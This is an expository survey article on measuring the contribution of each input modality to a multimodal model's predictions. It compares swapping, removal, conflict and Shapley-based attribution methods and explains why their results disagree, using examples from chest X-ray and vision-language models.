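# Measuring how much each input modality contributes to a multimodal model's prediction, and why attribution methods disagree

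## What it means for a modality to contribute to a prediction

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as images, text, audio or tables of laboratory values. Each kind is called a modality. For example, a hospital's model may take a chest X-ray together with the radiologist's written report. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a modality's contribution as the extent to which it influences the model's predictions. Expressing this as a number is hard because "influences" can mean several things, and because once a network has mixed its inputs, there is no record of which modality each piece of information came from.

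A near-zero contribution from a modality does not necessarily mean something is wrong. *What is Multimodality?* (2021) points out that a dataset can contain both video and language while the task needs only one of them.

### From inputs to a score

Most multimodal networks begin with a separate encoder for each modality, a sub-network that turns raw data into vectors, or lists of numbers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image often enters as a grid of small patches, also called tokens. The encoder gives each token a vector, called an embedding, that later layers use. It may then combine the embeddings into one vector for the whole image or document.

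*Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* (Hussain, Masood and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this type, which takes a chest X-ray and the matching radiology report and gives probabilities for 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung. The image encoder receives 224 by 224 pixels. The text encoder, a language model trained on biomedical writing, receives up to 512 tokens. Each pathway outputs 512 numbers, and the simplest version of the network joins the two lists and passes all 1,024 numbers to a final classification layer.

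That joining step is called fusion. In early fusion, the network combines the modalities while it still has layers to go, so a word in the question can change how it processes a patch of the image. In late fusion, a separate encoder fully processes each modality, and the model combines only the resulting summaries. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives LXMERT, a 2019 model for answering questions about images, as an example of early fusion. LXMERT's image and text pathways exchange information through attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors. The paper's example of late fusion is CLIP, which encodes an image and a caption separately and multiplies the results into a matching score.

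The labels vary across fields. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Alfattni, 2026) uses "late" only for systems that combine the predictions of separately trained models, and puts attention between modalities in a third category, intermediate fusion. Large vision-language models follow another pattern, in which an adapter converts image embeddings into a form that a language model can process alongside words.

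Fusion makes a modality's contribution hard to measure because, once layers mix image and text, the effect of a word may depend on the picture. If a model only added an image score to a text score, each modality's contribution could be read directly from its score.

The network's final layer produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. For a yes/no finding, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Solving for z gives z = log(p/(1 − p)), so the logit of a yes/no output is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%. When a model picks one answer out of many, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and a single logit is no longer a log-odds on its own.

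### Reliance, performance and informativeness

A modality's contribution to a prediction can mean three things. The first is reliance, which is how much the trained model's output depends on the modality, whether or not the output is correct. The second is contribution to performance, which is how much of the model's accuracy depends on the modality. The third is informativeness, which is how much the modality reveals about the correct answer. Informativeness is a property of the data, so it doesn't depend on how a particular model uses the modality.

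The X-ray system shows how far apart the answers can lie. Hussain and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With both inputs the simplest version reached 0.9957, averaged over the labels. With the report alone, the same trained network reached 0.9955, and with the X-ray alone 0.5804. Going by performance, the image is close to worthless. Yet an image-only model that the team trained separately reached 0.7896. The X-rays hold a good deal of information about the findings, and joint training left most of it unused. (Part of the fall to 0.5804 may come from the removal itself, since nobody had adapted the network to work with a missing input.)

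The report's near-perfect score also needs a caveat, because the labels in this dataset come from radiology reports and the text input is therefore close to a copy of them. A modality's informativeness always depends on which labels the dataset records.

A model can also rely on a modality without that modality improving its accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank criticise a common measure of vision's contribution, accuracy with image and text minus accuracy with text alone. If the model gets a question wrong with the image, it most likely gets it wrong without the image too, so vision scores 0, although the model may have used the image heavily and wrongly. The measure also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. Given a photo of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model outputs "no match". It still outputs "no match" when the photo is removed, so vision again scores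 0.

Models with similar accuracy can rely on each modality to very different degrees. *What are you looking at?* (Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on the same chest X-rays and reports but with different image encoders. Their mean AUROC scores were 0.892 and 0.904. The team masked parts of each input and measured how much the outputs changed. By this measure, the image supplied 59% of the total contribution in one network and 2% in the other.

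A related distinction appears throughout the wider literature on explaining models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that an explanation can be faithful to either the model or the data, and that the choice should depend on the application. A lender who has to justify refusing a loan needs to know what the model did, while a biologist looking for genes that drive a disease cares about the data.

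People measure a modality's contribution for different reasons. One is to catch models that ignore the image. A model can say that a banana is yellow without using the image, and Sim and colleagues describe a counting test in which a model answered "two" 51% of the time. *Perceptual Score* (2021) therefore recommends reporting a model's reliance on each modality alongside its accuracy. Accuracy alone can suggest that a model ignores the image, but can't show whether it does. In *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions*, two chatbots answered about 70% of image-based medical exam questions correctly, and removing the images made no significant difference to their accuracy. Individual answers may still have changed, with some becoming correct and others incorrect.

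A small contribution from the image alone is also weak evidence that a model neglects the image. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates information that only one modality supplies from information that either modality supplies and information that appears only when both are present. The vision-only part stayed below 0.03 bits for every model and benchmark tested, but some model families still relied on the two modalities jointly, while others relied on the language model's priors.

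Auditors of clinical models have a similar worry, with higher stakes. One of Gapp and colleagues' networks was built to predict relapse in head and neck cancer from CT-based images and patient data, but the images' measured contribution was 0%. An encoder of the same type, trained on the images alone, ranked patients better than the combined network did (0.678 against 0.605, where 0.5 is chance). Auditors can also check individual cases. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method that compares each prediction's modality profile with those of a training population and sends the unusual ones to a human.

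It is less clear whether such figures help the person receiving the prediction. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that practitioners have asked for evidence broken down by modality. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and some also saw separate estimates based on the photos and the specifications. Seeing the two estimates made people follow the advice more when the estimates agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether the estimates agreed or not. The experiment did not test contribution scores, but they probably also risk making people rely more on advice that is no more accurate. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, asked people to predict a model's answers to questions about images. People who saw only importance weights within each modality got 55% right, while those who also saw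 how the modalities interacted and what the model's internal features responded to got 82% right. Each condition had only three people, so this is weak evidence at most.

A hospital deciding which expensive test to order needs to know how informative each one is. *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* divides credit for test-set AUROC among 11 data sources in four modalities, assigning a model with no data an AUROC of 0.5. Images received the most credit for chest diagnoses, and time-series records received the most for predicting length of stay and death within 48 hours. Such comparisons need caution because, as Sim and colleagues point out, adding a modality also adds trainable parameters, which can raise accuracy even when the new input is irrelevant. Alfattni insists that an input also be available when the decision is made, which rules out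 a final radiology report if the model must make the diagnosis before the report is written.

### One example or a whole dataset

A contribution score can describe a single prediction or a whole dataset, and the two may differ considerably. For one patient whose X-ray showed a support device, Gapp and colleagues measured a contribution of 24% from the image and 76% from the text. Over the full test set, the same network's contributions were 13% and 87%. An average can also hide differences between cases. A network that uses only the image in half of its cases and only the text in the rest averages 50% for each without ever combining them.

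A modality's average contribution across examples can depend on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging. Parcalabescu and Frank convert each example's contributions into percentages and then average them. Gapp and colleagues average the raw changes in output and then convert the averages into percentages. Suppose the image moves the output by 9 and the text by 1 in one example, and by 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The image's contribution is 50% under the first method and 83% under the second, because the first example's total change is ten times as large and therefore has more weight in the raw average.

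Some scores exist only for a dataset. AUROC, for example, compares patients with one another, so it can't be computed for a single patient. Prediction error can be computed for each example and then averaged over a dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents SAGE, a dataset-level score that defines importance as predictive power. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that SAGE equals the average of a score computed on each example's error.

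### The notation v(S) and the choices behind a score

Most of the methods can share one notation. Let S be the set of modalities for which the model receives the real input, and let v(S) be the model's score when a stand-in, called the reference or baseline, replaces everything else. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where the inputs are players, S is a coalition and v(S) is what the coalition earns.

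A hypothetical classifier receives a chest X-ray and a report and gives the log-odds that the patient has fluid around the lung. Its scores for one patient are shown below with the corresponding probabilities.

| Inputs present | v(S), log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| image | 3 | 0.95 |
| text | 1 | 0.73 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 |

Turning four such values into a contribution for each modality requires further decisions. Covert and colleagues showed that three choices specify each of 26 existing explanation methods: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to score, and how to summarise the effects. They recombined these choices to produce more than 60 new methods. Measuring the contributions of modalities involves five choices rather than three.

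- Someone has to pick the output that v measures, which could be the log-odds, the probability, the final yes or no, or the model's error.
- A reference has to fill the gap that a removed input leaves, and a black image, an average image and another patient's X-ray are all candidates.
- The image alone adds 3 and the text alone adds 1, yet together they add 6, so some rule must assign the remaining 2.
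- Methods that score single words and image patches need a way to pool those scores by modality, and keeping or dropping the minus signs is part of it.
- The examples on which the analyst runs the measurement, and the way of averaging over them, fix what the final figure describes.

Some methods use gradients or attention mass (the total attention weight on one modality's tokens) instead of computing v(S), but they still require several of the same decisions.

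Changing any one of these choices can change the answer for the same model, and published studies disagree on whether LXMERT relies more on text or on images. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. Their reporting checklist covers the output, the grouping of features, the reference and the definition of v. *APOEFormer*, which describes a model that predicts whether a patient carries a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, reports much of this. Its modality score uses Shapley values (the average change in score when an input is restored, taken over all possible orders of restoring the inputs), with an all-zero embedding as the reference, and averages absolute values over patients and embedding dimensions.

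In the table above, how much the report seems to contribute depends on the choice of output. In log-odds, the report adds 1 on its own and 3 when the model already has the image, so it looks more valuable alongside the image. In probability, it adds 0.23 on its own and less than 0.05 on top of the image, so it looks nearly redundant once the model has the image. If a clinic acts only on probabilities above 90%, the image alone determines the decision and the report has no effect.

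In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared Shapley values on two output scales for simple yes/no models with two independent features. When the output is measured in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature, but when it is measured as a probability, the Shapley value also depends on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary. The choice of scale can change whether a feature's credit is positive or negative, and which of the two features ranks as more important.

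## Behavioural tests: removing, swapping or contradicting a modality

The most direct way to measure a modality's contribution is to remove or alter that modality and see how the model's answers change. These behavioural tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose internals are secret. Most compute a leave-one-out effect, which is the score (usually accuracy) with every modality present minus the score with one missing.

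### Swapping a modality between examples

*Perceptual Score* introduced a method in 2021 that removes a modality by swapping it. For a model that answers questions about photos, the analyst replaces the photo for each test question with one from a randomly chosen test example and checks whether the answer is still correct. The analyst repeats this with several photos (five in the original experiments) and averages the results. If the model correctly answers "red" when asked the colour of a bus, and gives the same answer for only one of five replacement photos, its accuracy on this example falls from 1 to 0.2, so the photo's score is 0.8. The score is negative if the model was wrong with the real photo but right with some of the replacements. Averaged over the test set, the score is the accuracy the model loses when the photos are replaced.

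Swapping has no settings to tune, and every borrowed photo is at least a real photo, although other replacements can give different scores.

A raw drop in accuracy is hard to compare across tasks and models, so the method divides it by one of two numbers. Task normalisation divides by the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Model normalisation divides by the model's own accuracy with intact inputs. The choice of divisor can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the most common answer is right 40% of the time, which leaves a gap of 60 points.

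| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy with swapped photos | 50% | 25% |
| Drop | 30 points | 25 points |
| Task-normalised score | 30/60 = 50% | 25/60 = 42% |
| Model-normalised score | 30/80 = 37.5% | 25/50 = 50% |

Model A loses more points, but Model B loses a larger share of its correct answers. On a single dataset, task normalisation divides every model's drop by the same number, so it ranks models in the same order as the raw drops.

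The same reversal appears in the published results for two older models, BAN and LMH, on a large set of questions about photos. BAN's accuracy was 65.7% and fell by 30.6 points when the photos were swapped, while LMH's was 54.3% and fell by 26.4 points. BAN relies more on the image after task normalisation (44.6% against 38.5%), but LMH does after model normalisation (48.6% against 46.6%). LMH was built to avoid shortcuts in question wording, so the model-normalised ranking is probably closer to what the networks do.

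A weakness of model normalisation is that it produces low scores on easy-to-guess questions, because a model keeps the points it would get by guessing, whatever happens to the photo. BAN's model-normalised image score is 21% on yes/no questions and 71% on questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no. After task normalisation, which allows for guessing, the scores are 35% and 42%. *Perceptual Score* recommends looking at both scores.

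The method also helped to explain the suspiciously high accuracy of a model called CSS, which did best of three models on a dataset deliberately designed with different answer patterns in the training and test questions. Swapping the photos lowered its score on yes/no questions by only 0.6 points. The artificial examples in CSS's training data had evened out the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, which brought them closer to the test set for some types of question. LMH, trained on the same examples without changes to any photo or question, came within 0.4 points of CSS's accuracy.

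A test on artificial data shows that the score depends on the model as well as the data. Each of two modalities contained a hidden number, and the label depended on whether the product of the two numbers was positive. A logistic regression, which can't multiply its inputs, performed at chance, and swapping either modality changed its accuracy little. A small neural network reached 100%, and swapping either modality lowered its accuracy by about 50 points. The two drops add up to 100 points, although the network was only 50 points above chance, because it needed both modalities to predict the label. Such drops therefore can't be treated as shares of a total without a further rule for dividing the credit.

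### Hiding one modality while the model predicts the other

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested separately how much images help with text and how much text helps with images. They studied five image-and-text models that extended the language model BERT and had trained on the same captioned images. Such models learn by predicting hidden words in a caption and the type of object in a hidden region of an image. The researchers tested the models on these same two tasks, using 1,000 photos with five captions each. Annotators had already linked phrases in the captions to the objects they describe.

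To see how much vision helps with language, the team hid a phrase such as "girl" and had the model predict it with the whole image, without the matching object, and without any image. An average feature vector replaced the missing image regions. To see how much language helps with vision, the team hid an object and had the model predict its category with the whole caption, without the matching phrase, and without any caption.

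Removing the image made the models up to 25% worse at predicting words. Removing the caption made them only 1% to 10% worse at predicting objects, and hiding just the matching phrase made them 0.5% to 3% worse. These percentages come from different error measures, so they are not strictly comparable. However, a comparison with a text-only BERT trained on the same captions also suggests that the image helped, since the models predicted words better than BERT with the image and worse without it.

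Hiding only the matching object had a fairly small effect on word prediction compared with hiding the whole image. Part of the reason was leakage from overlapping image regions, and hiding more of those regions increased the effect.

Changing the models' starting weights, the training objective and the amount of overlap hidden made little difference to the imbalance. The remaining possible cause was the training labels. An automatic object detector had supplied the object categories, and its top choice agreed with the human label in only 38% of the cases that could be compared. The correct word "girl" in a caption is little help in predicting a wrong label. The models still made almost no use of captions when scored against human labels, which is consistent with their having learned during training to rely little on captions. Nobody retrained them on clean labels, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

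Swapping tests from the same year mostly found that text mattered more than images, the opposite of what Frank and colleagues found. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the disagreement to using performance as the measure. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ. If someone swaps the question, the model answers a different question, so its accuracy has to drop sharply. Recognising an object in a photo never requires a caption in this way. On questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, BAN's accuracy fell to 4% with swapped questions and 16% with swapped photos.

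### Making modalities contradict each other

In a conflict test, each modality supports a different answer, and the analyst records which answer the model gives. For example, the picture shows a red square and the text calls it blue.

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, ran such a test on ten models that accept text, images and audio. They sorted an existing dataset into six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and built 1,000 examples in which the text, image and audio came from three different categories. All 20 combinations of categories appeared equally often. The text was a short statement, for example that a bird is squawking. The model chose which of three labels, listed in random order, best described the example. A modality's selection rate is the percentage of examples in which the model chose that modality's label, so a model with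 no preference would score 33% for each modality.

Eight of the ten models chose the image's label more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 82% of the time. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text's label 52% of the time. Every model chose the audio's label less than 21% of the time. Earlier work on image-and-text models had mostly reported a preference for text.

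The team also tested the modalities in pairs. All ten models followed images more often than text or audio, and text more often than audio. So the two models that followed text most often in the three-way test switched to the image when the audio was removed, even though one of them, Ming-Lite-Omni, had followed the audio only 1% of the time. A model's selection rate therefore depends on which modalities are present, and other studies have found several other factors that change it.

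One is the form of the evidence. A photo shows a cat, whereas a sentence states that there is a cat, so a test that sets a photo against a sentence varies the form of the evidence as well as the modality. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated form from modality in *Tri-PvP*, using 8,000 three-way conflicts in which the image was either a photo or a picture of a written sentence, and the audio was either a natural recording or speech. The image was still the most common choice in 18 of 20 combinations of model and evidence. But when the audio was speech, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photos 49.7% of the time and pictures of sentences only 12.7%. When the image was a photo, Gemma 4 followed natural recordings 0.9% of the time and speech 25.4%. Some of the apparent neglect of audio is therefore neglect of sounds other than speech.

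Piao and colleagues also let the models answer freely. When all three inputs were statements, Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out the conflict or declined to pick a side 60.1% of the time. A test with three fixed options misses this behaviour, which is arguably the right one when no source is more reliable than another.

It is also unclear how to classify an answer that matches writing inside a picture, since it could count as following either the image or the text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" on it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, though the test used only one drawing.

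The order of the inputs can also change which modality a model follows. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a passage of text and an image of a different passage, each supporting a different wrong answer. Reversing the order reversed the preferred modality in eight models on one dataset and six on the other. InternVL3-8B is an extreme case. Among the cases where it consistently followed one source, it followed the text about 97% of the time when the text came last, and the image about 79% of the time when the image came last.

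Finally, a model may follow the image simply because the image is easier to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tried to separate ease from preference. They gave each model the text alone and then the image alone, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word. From the text entropy H(t) and the image entropy H(v), they calculated relative uncertainty:

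2 × (H(t) − H(v)) / (H(t) + H(v))

A negative value means that the model is more certain about the text than the image. For example, if H(t) is 0.5 and H(v) is 1.5, the value is −1. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this value rose. A model's balance point is the value at which it follows text and image equally often. A balance point of −1 would indicate a strong preference for images, because the model would have to be much more certain about the text to follow it as often as the image.

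This changed how two models compared. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because the images in this dataset were easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, and so the stronger underlying preference for images. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3. As the images got worse, the model's accuracy on images alone declined gradually, but when the image and text conflicted, it switched abruptly from following the image to following the text.

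Even a well-controlled conflict test measures only which modality a model follows when the modalities disagree. In ordinary data they mostly agree, and a model that follows the image in 80% of conflicts might answer ordinary questions the same way with either input missing. Its selection rate therefore does not show that the image contributes 80% to its predictions.

### Removing a modality or retraining without it

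All these tests change the inputs of a trained model. An analyst can instead train a new model without the modality and compare its accuracy with the original's. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) explains that removing an input shows what the trained model relies on, while retraining shows how much performance would drop if developers had to build the model without that input.

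Each procedure has drawbacks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that accuracy may fall after removal either because information is gone or because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data. Retraining avoids this ambiguity because the new model is trained on the same kind of input it is tested on. But *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that the retrained model's predictions don't come from the original model. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) explains that it requires one additional model for each input under test, while plugging an average value into the existing model requires none.

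The two procedures can give opposite answers. *Perceptual Score* tests models on SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model sees a video, a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The best full model was 67.4% accurate, and swapping the videos lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points. A classifier trained on the proposed answers alone was 68.7% accurate. Correct answers tended to have a positive tone, and even an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7%. Swapping therefore suggests that the video contributes a little, while retraining suggests that developers could drop both the video and the question without losing accuracy.

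Redundancy explains many such cases. If a scan and a blood test reveal the same thing, a model retrained without the scan learns to use the blood test and loses no accuracy. The original model may have relied entirely on the scan, in which case it would fail if the scanner broke down. A hospital planning for equipment failure therefore needs to know how its installed model performs when the scan is removed. Retraining without the scan is the relevant test for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner.

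*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on questions from six benchmarks, without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, a model-normalised drop of 20–30%, and they often described images that did not exist. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly, so the wording of the prompt affects how much the image appears to contribute.

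The same team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's text gives away many answers, but it is not evidence that the other models ignored the X-rays.

Accuracy without images also needs a comparison with guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that normally scores 60% would keep 42% of its accuracy by picking at random. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models answered 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model was right on 46% of them. On the multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, below the 70% that five models guessing at random would have reached. On open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones, it was 17.5%, which is more informative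 because lucky guesses are much rarer there.

### Whether accuracy is the right thing to measure

Parcalabescu and Frank's objections to accuracy-based scores also apply to swapping. These scores don't count a modality's contribution to wrong answers, so every modality's score is small when a model performs badly overall, as it may on a task it wasn't trained for. Dividing by the model's accuracy raises the scores but still leaves out contributions to wrong answers.

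Measuring accuracy can also hide a modality's influence. Many models that judge whether a caption fits a photo count any probability above 50% as a match. If the photo moves that probability from 95% to 55%, the answer stays the same and the photo's accuracy-based score is zero.

Their other objection, that the photo also gets no credit when a model correctly rejects a mismatched caption, is right for a single pair but weaker for a whole dataset. Suppose half the pairs match and the model judges every pair correctly. After the photos are swapped, it rejects nearly every pair, so its accuracy drops from 100% to about 50% because it is now wrong on the pairs that used to match. Always giving the same answer would also be right 50% of the time, so the task-normalised score is 50/50, or 100%, which is sensible for a task that is impossible without the photo. The score fails when the dataset contains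 only mismatched pairs, or when the aim is to explain one prediction.

A simple fix is to count how many answers change after a swap, whether or not they were correct. This detects reliance on a modality even when the model's answer is wrong, but it still misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Parcalabescu and Frank instead use Shapley values to measure changes in the model's output itself.

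There is still a good case for keeping accuracy, because some users care about it. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that performance needs its own measure and report accuracy alongside their score. *Perceptual Score* also accepts that people may want one number to reflect both how much a model uses a modality and how well it does the task. For a clinic deciding whether to pay for a scan, the change in accuracy is the better guide, because the clinic gains nothing if the scan shifts a model's probabilities without improving its diagnoses. A developer trying to find out why the model makes mistakes needs a measure based on the model's output instead.

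## What is put in the place of a removed modality

A trained network normally needs something in every input slot, so an analyst who removes a chest X-ray has to put a reference input in its place. In the earlier example of the patient with fluid around the lung, the text alone scored 1 with a black image as the reference. That score would probably change if the reference were another patient's X-ray.

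Covert and colleagues set two requirements for removing an input properly. The score must match the original model's when every input is present, and it must not depend on the real value of any input that has been removed. Blurring an image fails the second requirement because large, smooth shapes such as mountains remain visible after blurring.

### Fixed values

The simplest reference replaces every number in the removed modality with 0. This represents absence only if the network treats 0 as "nothing here". In many images 0 is black, and Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels are also features. Air looks dark on an X-ray, for example, so a model may detect a collapsed lung from a dark area beside the lung. Blacking out that area changes little, so a zero reference would understate its importance. In a patient table, a 0 under "smoker" records the patient as a non-smoker. Gapp and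 colleagues recommend giving each yes/no field two numbers, such as (1, 0) for yes and (0, 1) for no, so that (0, 0) means neither.

For text, the usual equivalent is a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Models trained to predict hidden words were given this symbol many times, but usually with most of the sentence visible, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unlike their training data.

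Another fixed reference is the training mean, which shows how much the prediction depends on this patient differing from the average. But the average may not resemble any real example. The mean of ImageNet, a large photo collection, is a uniform grey image, and the mean of a yes/no field might be 0.4.

Any fixed reference also gives no credit to an input that happens to equal it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both of which are 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, since the product is 0 unless both are present. Changing the reference to (1, 0) gives the second input all the credit for the same prediction, because replacing the first input's 1 with another 1 changes nothing.

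### Data from other examples

The analyst can replace the missing modality with that of a randomly chosen example instead of a fixed value, as *Perceptual Score* does, and average over many such swaps. For a model that takes an X-ray and a written report, this measures how the output would change if the patient had somebody else's X-ray. Each substituted X-ray is realistic, but its pairing with the report may not be. A report that describes a broken rib might be paired with an image of intact ribs, and a diagnostic model has probably seen few such pairs. Mismatches are less of a problem for a model that judges whether captions fit photos, because its training data contains many of them.

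Drawing the whole modality from one example matters, because an image with every pixel from a different patient would be noise. Covert and colleagues describe an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each feature separately, which may be reasonable for a table of unrelated measurements.

To avoid mismatched pairs, the analyst can draw a replacement that fits the remaining modalities, such as an X-ray that could plausibly belong with this report. The score then estimates what the model would output, on average, for patients with this report. Doing this well requires a second model of how X-rays and reports go together, and its errors affect the contribution scores. Other methods instead train a surrogate, a separate network that learns to imitate the original model's output from partial inputs, so their scores depend partly on how good the imitation is.

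A less realistic replacement can sometimes lead to better predictions. In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease and generates the internal representation of any missing modality from the patient's other data. They trained the generator either to match the original representation number by number or to match only its direction. Matching only the direction gave less accurate reconstructions but better diagnoses, with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, here averaged over three diagnoses) of 64.6% against 61.7%. A generator tuned for diagnosis may therefore be a poor choice for measuring contributions, because its output need not resemble what the missing test would have shown.

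### Networks that can handle a missing input

If developers hide modalities at random during training, the network can learn to handle missing ones. They can replace a hidden modality with a placeholder vector learned during training, or drop its tokens so that a transformer processes a shorter sequence. Even zeros can work here, since the network learns that a block of zeros means "missing". Removing a modality from a network trained this way shows the analyst what the model predicts when that modality is unavailable.

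Leaving a modality out or replacing it with a learned placeholder only works if the model was trained with missing inputs. To a model that always had complete data, an empty slot or a shorter sequence is as unfamiliar as a black image, and retraining it to handle missing inputs produces a different model. A learned placeholder also doesn't adapt to the individual case. Wan and colleagues criticise an earlier system that learns one substitute for each combination of available modalities, because two patients who lack the same test get the same substitute even if their other results are very different.

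A generated counterfactual is an edited version of the real input that would lead to another prediction, such as the same X-ray without the fluid. Comparing the two shows which details made the model predict fluid rather than no fluid. Because most of the image stays the same, the comparison measures the contribution of the edited details, not of the whole image. The result also depends on which alternative the analyst picks and on whether the editing tool changes anything else.

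### Marginal and conditional replacement

Researchers call random borrowing marginal replacement and matched drawing conditional replacement. Written with f for the model, x for the patient's real data and X for the data of a random patient, the two scores are:

- marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x in S, X elsewhere)
- conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over patients whose data in S equals x

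If the modalities are independent, the two are equal. If they correlate, the two can differ even on whether a modality matters. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* showed this in 2023 with a model that uses only one of two related inputs.

Suppose a scan and a blood test are each positive in half of all patients, and they agree 90% of the time. A model outputs 1 if the scan is positive and 0 if it is negative, and it does not use the blood test. A particular patient tests positive on both.

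| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(scan) | 1 | 1 |
| v(blood test) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of scan | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of blood test | 0 | 0.2 |

The two versions of v differ only in the third row. In the marginal version, the scan comes from a random patient and is positive half the time. In the conditional version, the scan comes from a patient with a positive blood test and is positive 90% of the time.

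With two modalities, the Shapley value is the average of a modality's solo effect (what it adds to an empty input) and its leave-one-out effect. For the blood test, the conditional version gives (0.9 − 0.5)/2 + (1 − 1)/2 = 0.2, so the blood test gets 40% of the credit for a prediction that did not use it. If the two tests always agreed, the blood test would get 50%.

The blood test's leave-one-out effect is 0 with both marginal and conditional replacement, so an analyst who checked only this effect would not notice that the two methods disagree. The scan's leave-one-out effect is 0.5 with marginal replacement and 0.1 with conditional replacement. The lower figure makes the scan look nearly worthless, even though it is the only input the model uses.

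The main argument for marginal replacement is that it shows which inputs the model uses. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend it for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of body weight and body mass index, which rise and fall together. Marginal replacement can show which of the two a model uses, and this helps with debugging. It is also much easier to compute because it doesn't require a model of how the inputs relate.

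Marginal replacement can test the model on inputs that may never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the combinations this method needs for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. Aas and colleagues object that correlated features can then receive implausibly large scores, an objection Sarpong and Commey also describe.

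In the medical example, suppose the two tests always agree, and compare the scan-only model with one that outputs 1 only if both tests are positive. The two models make the same prediction for every patient. Marginal replacement gives the blood test no credit in the first model and half the credit in the second, and this difference comes entirely from combinations of results that no patient has. Conditional replacement splits the credit equally in both models. A supporter of marginal replacement could reply that such combinations do occur when a scanner breaks or a lab mislabels a sample, and that the two models would then behave differently.

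Crediting an input the model doesn't use can also be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so discriminated by race without recording race. If a model uses only the neighbourhood, conditional replacement could still give race some credit, which would flag neighbourhood as a possible proxy for race. But harmless correlations would be flagged too, so someone would still have to investigate each one.

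Chen and colleagues advise choosing the replacement method to suit the application, which seems right here. Marginal replacement is better for measuring reliance, because conditional replacement mixes reliance with informativeness. Modalities from the same patient usually correlate, so an analyst who uses marginal replacement on them should also check how the model behaves on mismatched inputs.

### Masking parts of each modality

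Gapp and colleagues chose fixed references for their occlusion method, which hides a small part of the input at a time. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a patient's complete data and record all its outputs.
2. Divide a modality into parts, such as image patches, words or table entries. Hide one part, run the model again, and record the absolute change in each output.
3. Repeat this for every part, add up the changes, and average the total over all patients.
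4. Do the same for the other modalities, and divide each modality's total by the sum over all of them.

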